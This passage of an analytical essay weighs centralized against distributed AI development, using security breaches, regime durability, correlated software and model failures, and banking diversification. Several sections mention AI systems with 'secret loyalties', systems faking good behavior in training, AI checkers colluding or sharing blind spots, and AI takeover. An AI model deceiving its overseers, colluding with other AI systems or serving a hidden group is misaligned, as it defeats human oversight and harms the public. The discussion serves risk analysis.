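The weakest-link formula gives a rough idea of how large this advantage could be. If three companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of having their model stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 14.3 percent. A single project would be safer even if it were twice as likely to have its model stolen as any one company. If half of each company's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a common supplier, the chance of at least one theft falls to 9.6 percent, so the case for merging the companies weakens as their security has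 more in common.

But thieves would also change their behavior. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks because it would be a more valuable target. The attacks might start earlier, leaving the project less time to build its defenses. If better security cut the success rate of each attempt by two-thirds, the project would still lose roughly all of that advantage if it attracted three times as many attempts as the separate companies would have faced in total, or if more skilled attackers brought the success rate back up.

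Some opportunities for attack depend on the number of security systems, and others on the number of employees and buildings. A project that hired many more people than the companies it replaced could therefore be easier to break into. The government could also provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it, and research might make such security cheaper.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude it is unclear whether a single project would reduce the chance of theft. They think such a project is more likely to keep the weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. On this view, centralization might result in one extra group holding the weights, instead of the many that would hold them if several companies developed AI. That difference still matters a great deal to anyone who mainly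 fears terrorists getting a copy.

Hadshar and Davidson see capture as a clearer argument against a single project. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. This would probably make it easier to build "secret loyalties" into an AI system, so that it serves a small group while appearing to serve the public. The project would have no Western competitor with similar abilities, and it would be closer to the government, which has only one president. Its designers could add checks and balances or require it to sell access to its models, but it would follow such rules as a matter of policy, while a company in a competitive market sells its best products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules.

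Their best guess, loosely held, is that centralization is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. Their strongest claim is that the overall effect is very unclear, and they say readers shouldn't be very confident that centralizing would be good. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to stop several companies from racing, if China sped up less than they expect, or if the danger from AI takeover or widely available weapons outweighed the danger from concentrated power, a comparison they had not modeled. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals at under 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and someone with a much higher estimate could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of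 either arrangement matters more than the choice between the two.

### The DigiNotar breach

No AI control regime has existed, so there is no record of one failing. The closest evidence comes from organizations that hold digital secrets many others rely on.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document in which an authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Browser makers decide which authorities their browsers accept. An intruder who can issue certificates in an accepted authority's name can therefore impersonate other websites.

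According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security company Fox-IT's final report to the Dutch government, an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, 2011. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, and DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments. But its firewall allowed many exceptions, and the intruder reached the certificate servers on July 1 by passing through other machines. He issued his first false certificate on July 10. He compromised all eight certificate servers. They generally stored their activity logs on the same machines, where he could alter them, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse.

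DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19. It revoked the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate covering Google's addresses. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had checked the certificate, 95 percent of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share one address and one person can use several.

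On August 28, 40 days after DigiNotar had detected the breach, the contents of the certificate became public. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that the Dutch government and the browser makers then took steps to limit the damage. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, and some could have been almost indistinguishable from genuine ones. The only safe course was to stop trusting every authority that the intruder might have used, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

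The failure was complete and final for DigiNotar but limited for certificate users generally, because browsers could reject one authority and still accept the others, and websites could get new certificates elsewhere. The Dutch government had a harder time because some of its online services used DigiNotar (IEEE Spectrum, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*). Browsers also withdrew trust too late to protect the Iranians whose email the attacker had already read.

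### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023 a hacking group that several investigators linked to the Chinese government began reading email stored on Microsoft's servers. It had a signing key, a secret number Microsoft used to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, published the most detailed report on the intrusion, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

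The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked passes let it open company and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on the service worldwide. The group entered the accounts of 22 organizations and 503 related individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

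The key was still in use because of an earlier failure. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It also had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. Its effort to avoid another outage thus made a different kind of central failure, the theft, much more damaging.

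The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on June 15, when its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, a detection rule the department had written set off several alerts. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. The department told Microsoft on June 16, and Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24. The hackers almost immediately went back to phishing, which suggests that the remedy worked. Nine months later, after investigating 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

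The hackers were spies interested in particular officials, which probably limited the harm more than any safeguard did. A group that wanted to publish or destroy as much email as possible could have used the same key against far more people. The case is therefore weak evidence that central failures stay limited, although it shows that people can repair some of them quickly.

The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft gives little support to "rarely", either. The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for a different state had reached senior accounts and source code. The Cyber Safety Review Board judged the 2023 intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had plenty of money for security, so a large budget evidently does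 not guarantee that failures will be rare. However, two cases chosen because they were failures cannot give us a failure rate, and many certificate authorities and cloud companies guard their keys for years without a known theft.

### Outsiders who can notice and withdraw

In both cases, outsiders limited the damage without holding the organization's secret keys. The State Department had a record of who had opened its Microsoft mailboxes, and the browser makers could remove DigiNotar from their own lists of accepted authorities. This partly answers the worry that every outside check on an AI authority gives someone else the capability and a chance to misuse it. To limit damage this way, outsiders need records they can inspect, the expertise to understand them and something they can withdraw.

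A stolen key or certificate, however, is useful only while other people's software accepts it, so they can make it worthless by rejecting it. If an AI regime issued digital permits that advanced chips needed to keep working, outsiders could revoke stolen permits much as they revoked DigiNotar's certificates. They could not do this to stolen model weights, which run on the thief's own computers without anyone else's acceptance.

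Whether an AI regime would leave such outsiders in place depends on what it centralizes. Under the treaty that MIRI drafted, the governments that signed would keep their own experts and intelligence services, and each could withdraw if it thought the inspectors were corrupt. A single project that employed most of the field's leading researchers would leave fewer outsiders able to recognize a problem. Its customers could leave only by giving up the most capable AI. The project might also decide what outsiders could see, as Microsoft did when it charged extra for the log that exposed the theft.

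Making the project international creates a further difficulty, because adding members strengthens the checks inside it but weakens those outside it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a project run by several democracies would be less likely to become a dictatorship, because the other members could oppose a government that turned authoritarian. It also notes that countries outside a project run by one government could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless they got the model weights too. They would find this harder against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. Countries left out would also have more reason to steal the weights or attack the project's facilities, which might make failures less rare.

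### How long captured regimes last

The claim that a central failure would be permanent usually refers to lock-in after capture or abuse. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", an essay from which he posted extracts on Econlib (2005). He asked whether the rapid end of past totalitarian regimes had been a lucky accident. In his view, such a regime lasts if it can keep choosing successors who share its beliefs. This is difficult while freer countries exist, because keeping up with them exposes the regime's future leaders to demoralizing outside influences. Caplan therefore saw danger in any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and in any political movement toward world government.

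In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his guess that there is a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. This figure averages over futures with and without a world government. "The Totalitarian Threat" also gives a conditional estimate of 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one. The smaller figure should therefore offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether to create a world government.

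Autocratic regimes in the historical record have, on average, lasted far less than a thousand years. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes in countries with more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. The data cover 4,587 country-years (one country observed for one year), so each regime accounts for at most about 16 years of the period on average. This understates how long the regimes lasted, since some began before 1946 and others were still in power in 2010.

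The political scientists also show why the end of a regime is a poor measure of recovery. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in these autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Since 1925, Iran has had a monarchy and then a theocracy, with no democratic period between them. The captors of an AI authority might likewise lose it to other captors, and most people would still have no say in how it was used. Preliminary results from the same data suggest that democracy is less likely to follow when a dictator had wide personal discretion or when the regime ended in violence. An authority that a few people could run with AI might well give them that kind of discretion.

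We can use a simple model to estimate how far AI would have to change this record to make lock-in likely. Suppose an autocracy has the same chance of collapsing every year, whatever happened before.

| Chance of collapse each year | Time until half of such regimes have collapsed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
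| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 percent, roughly one-seventieth of 5 percent. A technology that prevented nine in ten collapses would cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and half of the regimes would still be gone within about 140 years. A regime that lasts 140 years can ruin the lives of several generations, but permanence in Caplan's sense requires removing almost every way regimes now end, including those nobody has thought of.

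### What depends on AI replacing people

Regimes now end through coups, popular uprisings and lost elections, among other ways, and all of these depend on people ceasing to cooperate. Geddes and colleagues describe a small leadership group whose support every dictator must keep. In many dictatorships, the armed forces or the ruling party is the best-organized interest in that group. Buterin fears that AI and robots would let a handful of people rule alone, which implies that the group could shrink almost to nothing. If it did, the record since 1946 would be a poor guide to the future, because the rulers it covers needed other people.

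Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take this possibility furthest in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals indefinitely, and to build institutions of AI systems that pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. Such institutions would not face Caplan's problem of succession, since they need not die or be replaced by a generation with different beliefs. The argument depends on AI that can do all the work of government, defense and its own maintenance, and that reliably does what the rulers intended. If the AI is capable but unreliable, the rulers may lose power to it, and that loss could also be permanent.

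The claim that the first project to build AGI could become a world government depends on the same kind of replacement. Forethought describes a project that quickly automates more than 99 percent of the economy, builds its own army and disarms other countries without bloodshed. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and makes it conditional on rapid and sustained progress concentrated in one project. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a tail risk that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but thinks great abundance and freedom are also possible.

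Other claims about central failure do not depend on AI replacing anyone. With today's technology, thieves can steal a model and regulators can overlook a small developer. One autocracy can follow another for a century, as in Iran. A world government would leave its subjects no freer neighbors to compare it with, even if it employed only human police. But it could lose the support of those police, so without AI, removing outside rivals would make a bad regime last longer but probably not permanently. An 80,000 Hours overview, also posted on a discussion forum as *Stable totalitarianism*, ranks the danger somewhat below its highest priorities because several unlikely steps must all happen. A regime must first dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself.

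If AI replaced only some of the people rulers rely on, rulers would depend on fewer and different people. A government with robot soldiers still needs engineers to maintain them, power stations to run them and chips that other countries may make. Those workers could refuse, as soldiers once did, unless AI does their jobs too. Secret loyalties in the AI would be dangerous even before that point, because the engineers might believe the system served the public.

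Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that any central project should start as an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, an international project that began under similar temporary rules. The renegotiation would have to happen while the member governments could still refuse the project something it needed, such as electricity, chips or soldiers.

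## How independent separate defenders are

The case for distributed defense depends on defenders failing independently. Nobody has measured whether hospitals or banks do so when AI attacks them, but software engineers have tested a closely related idea since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely go wrong on the same input, and the vote will be much more reliable than any single program.

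In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

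The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

Shared teaching does not explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined, because they all appeared in programs from both universities. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as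 the others.

Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They tested only one small task, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

A year earlier, two researchers at NASA had worked out why this should happen. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)², even if their programmers never met. Averaging over all inputs gives

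P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate therefore doesn't make failures independent.

The same reasoning applies to layers of defense. Suppose that nine in ten attacks are easy to stop and each layer misses 4 percent of them, while one in ten is hard and gets past each layer 64 percent of the time. Each layer then fails 10 percent of the time on average. Two layers fail together on 4.2 percent of attacks and three on 2.6 percent, compared with 1 percent and 0.1 percent if their failures were independent. This happens even if the layers share no supplier or staff, because some attacks are hard for every layer to stop.

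Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they based their calculations on plausible guesses. In one case the average program failed on one input in 5,000. A vote among five programs was about 100 times more reliable than a single program, but it would have been more than 100,000 times more reliable if the programs had failed independently. They also found that adding programs can make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single program fails on it 60 percent of the time, a vote of three fails 65 percent of the time, and a vote of five 68 percent.

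### Forty-eight programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification and paired 23 models with three programming languages, running the models in five coding tools. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million random inputs.

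Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 under independence. That is 3.7 times the prediction, against roughly ten times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't establish that AI programmers are more independent than human ones, because the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which twenty fail. Ron and colleagues compared the programs in pairs, and in 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs had some fault, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the programs all failed on the same inputs. Those 16 included programs in all three languages.

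Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry calculation. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of the models calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is not always the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but they describe this largest group as a mathematical mistake.

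Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Diversity among AI programmers therefore removed about two thirds of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been about 0.3. These results come from only one task, and its specification had been public for decades before the models were trained.

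### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong answer. One dataset covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four possible answers each. The models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by guessing.

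Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often in their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An organization that chooses the two most accurate models on the market as independent checks may therefore be choosing two whose mistakes are among the most similar.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

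κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 81 percent of the questions. The measure κ is 0 when two models agree as often as they would with independent errors, and 1 when they always agree. If these two models agree on 90 percent of the questions, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that κ rises as models become more capable.

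The evidence from 2025 suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, two good models that both choose the right one will count as sharing an error. Neither study covers the much stronger models released since then. Both studies measure whether models give the same wrong answer, but a defender usually loses if both checks miss the attack, even if they make different mistakes.

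Better models may fail together less often even if their errors are more similar, because each model fails less often. Suppose that each of two layers fails 20 percent of the time and that a fifth of those failures are shared. By the beta-factor formula, both fail together 6.6 percent of the time. If better models cut each layer's failure rate to 5 percent but three fifths of those failures are shared, both fail together 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent if the layers were independent.

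These results weaken Naam's hope that rival companies' models will check one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a model from the Chinese Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

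Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends Eckhardt and Lee's argument to security work in which one AI writes software and another looks for flaws in it. The second AI may tend to miss the same flaws that the first tends to make, because both learned from much the same public code. Buying the two from different companies does not remove that overlap. To test for independence, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A result of 1 means the two are independent, and a higher result means they share blind spots. He presents his claim about whole security pipelines as a hypothesis, and suggests that rule-based analyzers and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover.

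### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

Developers try to prevent loss of control with alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system behave as its makers intend. They often describe their use of several techniques as layered defense. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether these layers would fail under the same conditions. They used the literature and their own reasoning to judge which of seven techniques could fail under each of seven conditions.

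| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The system behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations | 6 |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly | 4 |
| The system learns early in training to fake good behavior | 4 |
| Later training on a narrow task makes the system misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
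| AI systems collude with one another | 3 |
| Developers will not pay the extra cost of safety | 2 |

Five of these conditions defeat all three of the cheapest techniques, which are training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Competing companies tend to choose the cheap techniques, so companies that look separate may depend on the same assumptions. Dung and Mai recommend studying combinations with less overlap. One such combination pairs debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, with methods that find and alter a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. Only the first condition in the table defeats both.

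The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. Each entry is a judgment about whether a technique could fail, with no probability attached, so nobody can calculate a β from it. A different list of conditions would change the counts. Some entries are also doubtful. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion in their summary, but describe it as prone to both in their text. The most useful result is probably that six of the seven techniques rely on good behavior in training carrying over to new situations. If it doesn't carry over, adding more of these techniques will help little.

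### Attackers choose the input

The programming experiments used random inputs, but an attacker looks for the inputs that defeat the most defenders. In the earlier example with easy and hard attacks, three layers fail together on 2.6 percent of random attacks, but an attacker who sends only hard ones gets through all three 26 percent of the time. Correlation measured on random inputs therefore understates the danger from a capable opponent. Ghanem points out that an attacker may even be able to plant a shared weakness by targeting something the builder and the checker have in common, such as their training data.

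Diversity still makes attacks harder. The figures below, from Knight and Leveson's 1986 failure counts, give some idea of how much.

| An input that defeats | Number in a million | Average random tries to find one |
|---|---|---|
| One particular program (average) | 702 | 1,400 |
| At least one of the 27 programs | 16,461 | 61 |
| At least two | 1,255 | 800 |
| At least five | 119 | 8,400 |
| Eight | 2 | 500,000 |
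| More than eight | 0 | none found |

If all 27 defenders had used the same program, an input that defeated it would have defeated them all. With 27 different programs, none of a million inputs defeated more than eight. An attacker who wants to defeat all of them has to find several flaws and develop a way to exploit each one. The protection was similar for the AI-written programs, where one input could defeat the group of 16, a third of the total.

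The second row of the table shows that finding an input that defeats at least one of the programs is more than twenty times easier than finding one that defeats a particular program. Diversity therefore protects separate hospitals but does harm in the weakest-link case, for example if all 27 defenders hold copies of the same secret.

How long diversity protects defenders also depends on how hard flaws are to find. Random guessing is the slowest way to search, and Project Glasswing showed how quickly AI can find flaws. If AI cuts the effort of finding each new flaw to a tenth, an attacker can find ten different flaws with the effort that one used to take. Diversity would then slow an attack but might not stop it. The delay still helps if the first victims can warn the others.

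### When more guards make things worse

In "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether more security forces would make nuclear facilities safer, given that guards can themselves become a threat. He described three ways in which extra guards can backfire.

The first is that a guard may be working for the other side. As with the holders of a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one is an insider grows with the number of guards. An insider may also know how to disable the other layers, so adding one guard can make all the layers fail together. A security program that needs access to every computer it protects can likewise make them all fail together, and when customers rely on a single security vendor, they all share that weakness.

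Guards may also make less effort because they expect someone else to catch the intruder. Two inspectors who each skip half of their checks because the other is there may together catch no more than one who does them all. The beta-factor model treats each guard's probability of failure, p, as fixed, but here p rises for all the guards at once as their number, n, increases.

Sagan's third way is overcompensation. People who feel safer take greater risks, and a company that trusts its many layers may connect systems it would otherwise have kept apart. AI can strengthen this effect, because several AI checkers with the same blind spot will all approve the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that operators cannot easily tell such agreement from real confirmation, and recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in new or ambiguous situations.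 Knight and Leveson describe an older system with a similar weakness. Swedish railway signals turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results, but would not have done so if both programs made the same mistake.

### A beta factor for organizations

The beta-factor model can describe both programming experiments. In the 1986 experiment, when one student's program failed on an input, a second one chosen at random also failed on it about 2 percent of the time. For the AI-written programs, results for groups of three imply a figure of at least 11 percent. So although a single AI program failed only about half as often as a student's, a pair of AI programs failed together at least three times as often as a pair of students' programs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments drew their random inputs separately and judged answers against different reference programs.

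In the worked comparison of expected harm, the central regime did better when β was above 0.11. The two measured figures are close to that value or on either side of it, but they aren't enough to decide which regime is better for real defenders, because they come from short programs that solved a geometry problem. A hospital's failures also depend on its staff, its suppliers, its backups and how quickly it installs software fixes. Some of these factors vary more between hospitals than the programs varied from one another, while others, such as a popular billing system, may be identical.

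Even for one group of defenders, there may be no single β that fits every number of layers. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the correct β is 0.39 for two layers, 0.26 for three and 0.11 for five. Someone who measured β on pairs and applied it to five layers would overestimate the chance of a joint failure more than threefold. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that one number could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a shared error varies with the input. Extra layers keep helping in this example, as they do against nonlethal shocks, unless some attacks defeat every layer, for example by exploiting a flaw in software that all the layers run.

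Small values of β are also very hard to confirm. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software. Testers would need billions of uses to show that two layers fail together less than once in a billion uses, and no such record will exist for rare catastrophes.

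Records of ordinary breaches could still give a useful estimate for frequent failures. Investigators would have to note the cause of each breach and which other organizations that cause affected in the same period, as the nuclear industry does for failures of pumps and valves. To estimate θ directly, testers could also send the same simulated attacks to many organizations and count how many miss each one. Neither method would cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

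## How diversification raised systemic risk in finance

Defenders who start out different can become alike if each makes itself as safe as it can. Economists have studied this problem among banks, especially since the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A bank diversifies when it spreads its money over many assets, so that a loss on one of them matters less. But when every bank diversifies, this can increase systemic risk, the danger that many banks fail together.

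### Two banks and two assets

Suppose two assets have independent future values, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 0.2, because it then can't repay its depositors. If two banks each hold a different asset, each bank fails 20 percent of the time, and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time.

Now the banks trade so that each holds half of both assets. A bank then fails when the two values add up to less than 0.4. If we draw every possible pair of values as a point in a square with sides of 1, the pairs that cause failure fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.4. Its area is 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08, so each bank fails 8 percent of the time. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together. Each bank fails less than half as often as before, but joint failures are twice as common. In the beta-factor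 model, p has fallen from 0.2 to 0.08 and β has risen from 0 to 1.

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) models two banks and two independent assets. In the model, any swap of assets between the banks makes joint failure more likely. Wagner concluded that full diversification is no longer desirable if a joint crisis brings extra costs, and that the best amount of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

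The two-bank example shows how this happens. Suppose one bank's failure costs society 1 unit when the other bank survives and can take over some of its customers. If both fail, neither can do this, so the cost may be more than 2.

| Share each bank puts in the other's asset | Each bank fails | Both fail | Expected cost if a joint failure costs 2 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
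| None | 20% | 4% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| One fifth | 12.5% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| One third | 9% | 6% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Half | 8% | 8% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

If a joint failure costs only as much as the separate failures added together, full diversification is best for society. If a joint failure costs 5 units, it is best for each bank to put a third of its money in the other's asset, and above 17 units the banks should not diversify at all. Each bank would still split its money equally between the two assets in every case, because that makes its own failure least likely and other people bear most of the extra cost of a joint failure. A regulator must therefore choose between letting each bank make itself as safe as possible and requiring the banks to differ, which makes each one more likely to fail.

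More assets make the dilemma milder. With four independent assets, each bank could hold a different two. Each would then fail 8 percent of the time, but both would fail together only 0.64 percent of the time. If both banks held all four assets, each would fail just 1.7 percent of the time, but they would always fail together. Keeping the banks separate is then worthwhile only if a joint failure costs at least about 14 times as much as a single one.

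### When losses are very large

*Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) models financial firms that share risks because sharing is best for each of them. In the model, the harm to everyone else depends critically on the statistical distribution of the risks. In the best outcome for society, the firms share less risk than they would choose to, and massive collapses are less likely.

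Diversification can be bad even for the bank that does it when losses can be extremely large. Suppose that two assets each have an independent 1 percent chance of a loss so great that holding even half of the asset ruins a bank. A bank that holds only one asset fails 1 percent of the time. A bank that holds half of each fails if either asset collapses, which happens 1.99 percent of the time. If two banks that each held a different asset both diversify in this way, the chance that both fail rises about 200-fold, from 0.01 percent to 1.99 percent.

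Economists already knew that diversification can raise value at risk when losses have extremely fat tails and no upper limit. In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden found similar results for many risks with an upper limit, as long as the range of possible losses is wide enough.

The assumption that assets are independent is also least likely to hold in a crisis. Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, studied how returns on shares and other investments move together during extreme events, and found that diversification seems to disappear when investors need it most. If the two assets in the example always moved together, each bank would fail 20 percent of the time, always with the other, whether or not they traded. Banks that look different may already share a risk, and trading then adds little to it.

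### Debts between banks

Banks also lend to each other, so if one can't repay its debts, its lenders lose money and may fail too. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, asked which pattern of lending makes such a chain of failures least likely. In their main model all banks are the same size, and a bank that fails must abandon a long-term project, which is a loss to society.

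Suppose each of ten banks expects an income of 100 and must first pay 95 to outsiders such as depositors, workers and the tax authorities, leaving 5 to spare. Each also owes other banks a total of 100 and is owed the same amount by them. If one bank's income falls by 42, it has 63 left for the banks it owes after paying the outsiders, so those banks lose 37.

Suppose each of ten banks can absorb a loss of 5, and one of them loses 42, leaving its creditors to bear the other 37. If it had borrowed equally from the other nine banks, each would lose about 4.1 and survive. If each bank had instead borrowed from just one other, in a ring, the first creditor would lose all 37, absorb 5 and pass on 32, and so on until eight banks had failed. If the first bank had lost 60, its creditors would bear 55. Split equally among nine creditors, that is about 6.1 each, more than they can absorb, so all ten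 banks would fail.

| Who lends to whom | Banks that fail if one bank's income falls by 42 | If it falls by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | 8 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two groups of five, with no lending between them | 5 | 5 |

In general, when n banks each have s to spare, the safest lending pattern changes once the shock exceeds n × s, which is 50 here. Below that threshold, dense lending is safest because it uses every bank's spare money. Above it, dense lending is as bad as the ring, and a system divided into weakly connected groups does better. Several shocks at once lower the threshold, so if two banks are hit together, it falls to 25 for each.

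The total loss is 60 in either case, but outsiders bear 35 of it when the banks are in two groups and only 10 when all ten are connected. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two shock absorbers, the spare money of healthy banks and the claims of outsiders. Dividing the banks shifts more of the loss to outsiders but lets five banks finish their projects.

A regulator therefore needs some idea of how large the shocks will be. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that limits on how much one bank may lend to another could be counterproductive in large shocks if they were designed for small ones. Large shocks can matter even when they are rare. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that diversification becomes harmful when only about 2 percent of shocks come from a fat-tailed distribution.

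### The crisis of 2007–2008

According to *Default Cascades* (2012), researchers before the financial crisis had found that one bank's failure typically could not trigger others. They had used stress tests, which simulate a bank's failure and follow the losses. The crisis cast doubt on their methods, and it came after a large increase in diversification.

After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the countries of the European Union coordinated a rescue of their own financial institutions. Nistor and Ongena (2023), in *The Impact of Policy Interventions on Systemic Risk across Banks*, cite an estimate of 3.65 trillion euros for the rescue. Because governments' tools included debt guarantees, loans and purchases of bad assets, the sum measures how much help they thought the banks needed at once, and the banks' losses may have been much smaller. It also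 doesn't show how much of the trouble came from diversification, since banks had borrowed heavily and made many bad loans as well. The crisis is good evidence that supposedly separate banks can get into trouble together, but the claim that diversification helped cause this rests mostly on models.

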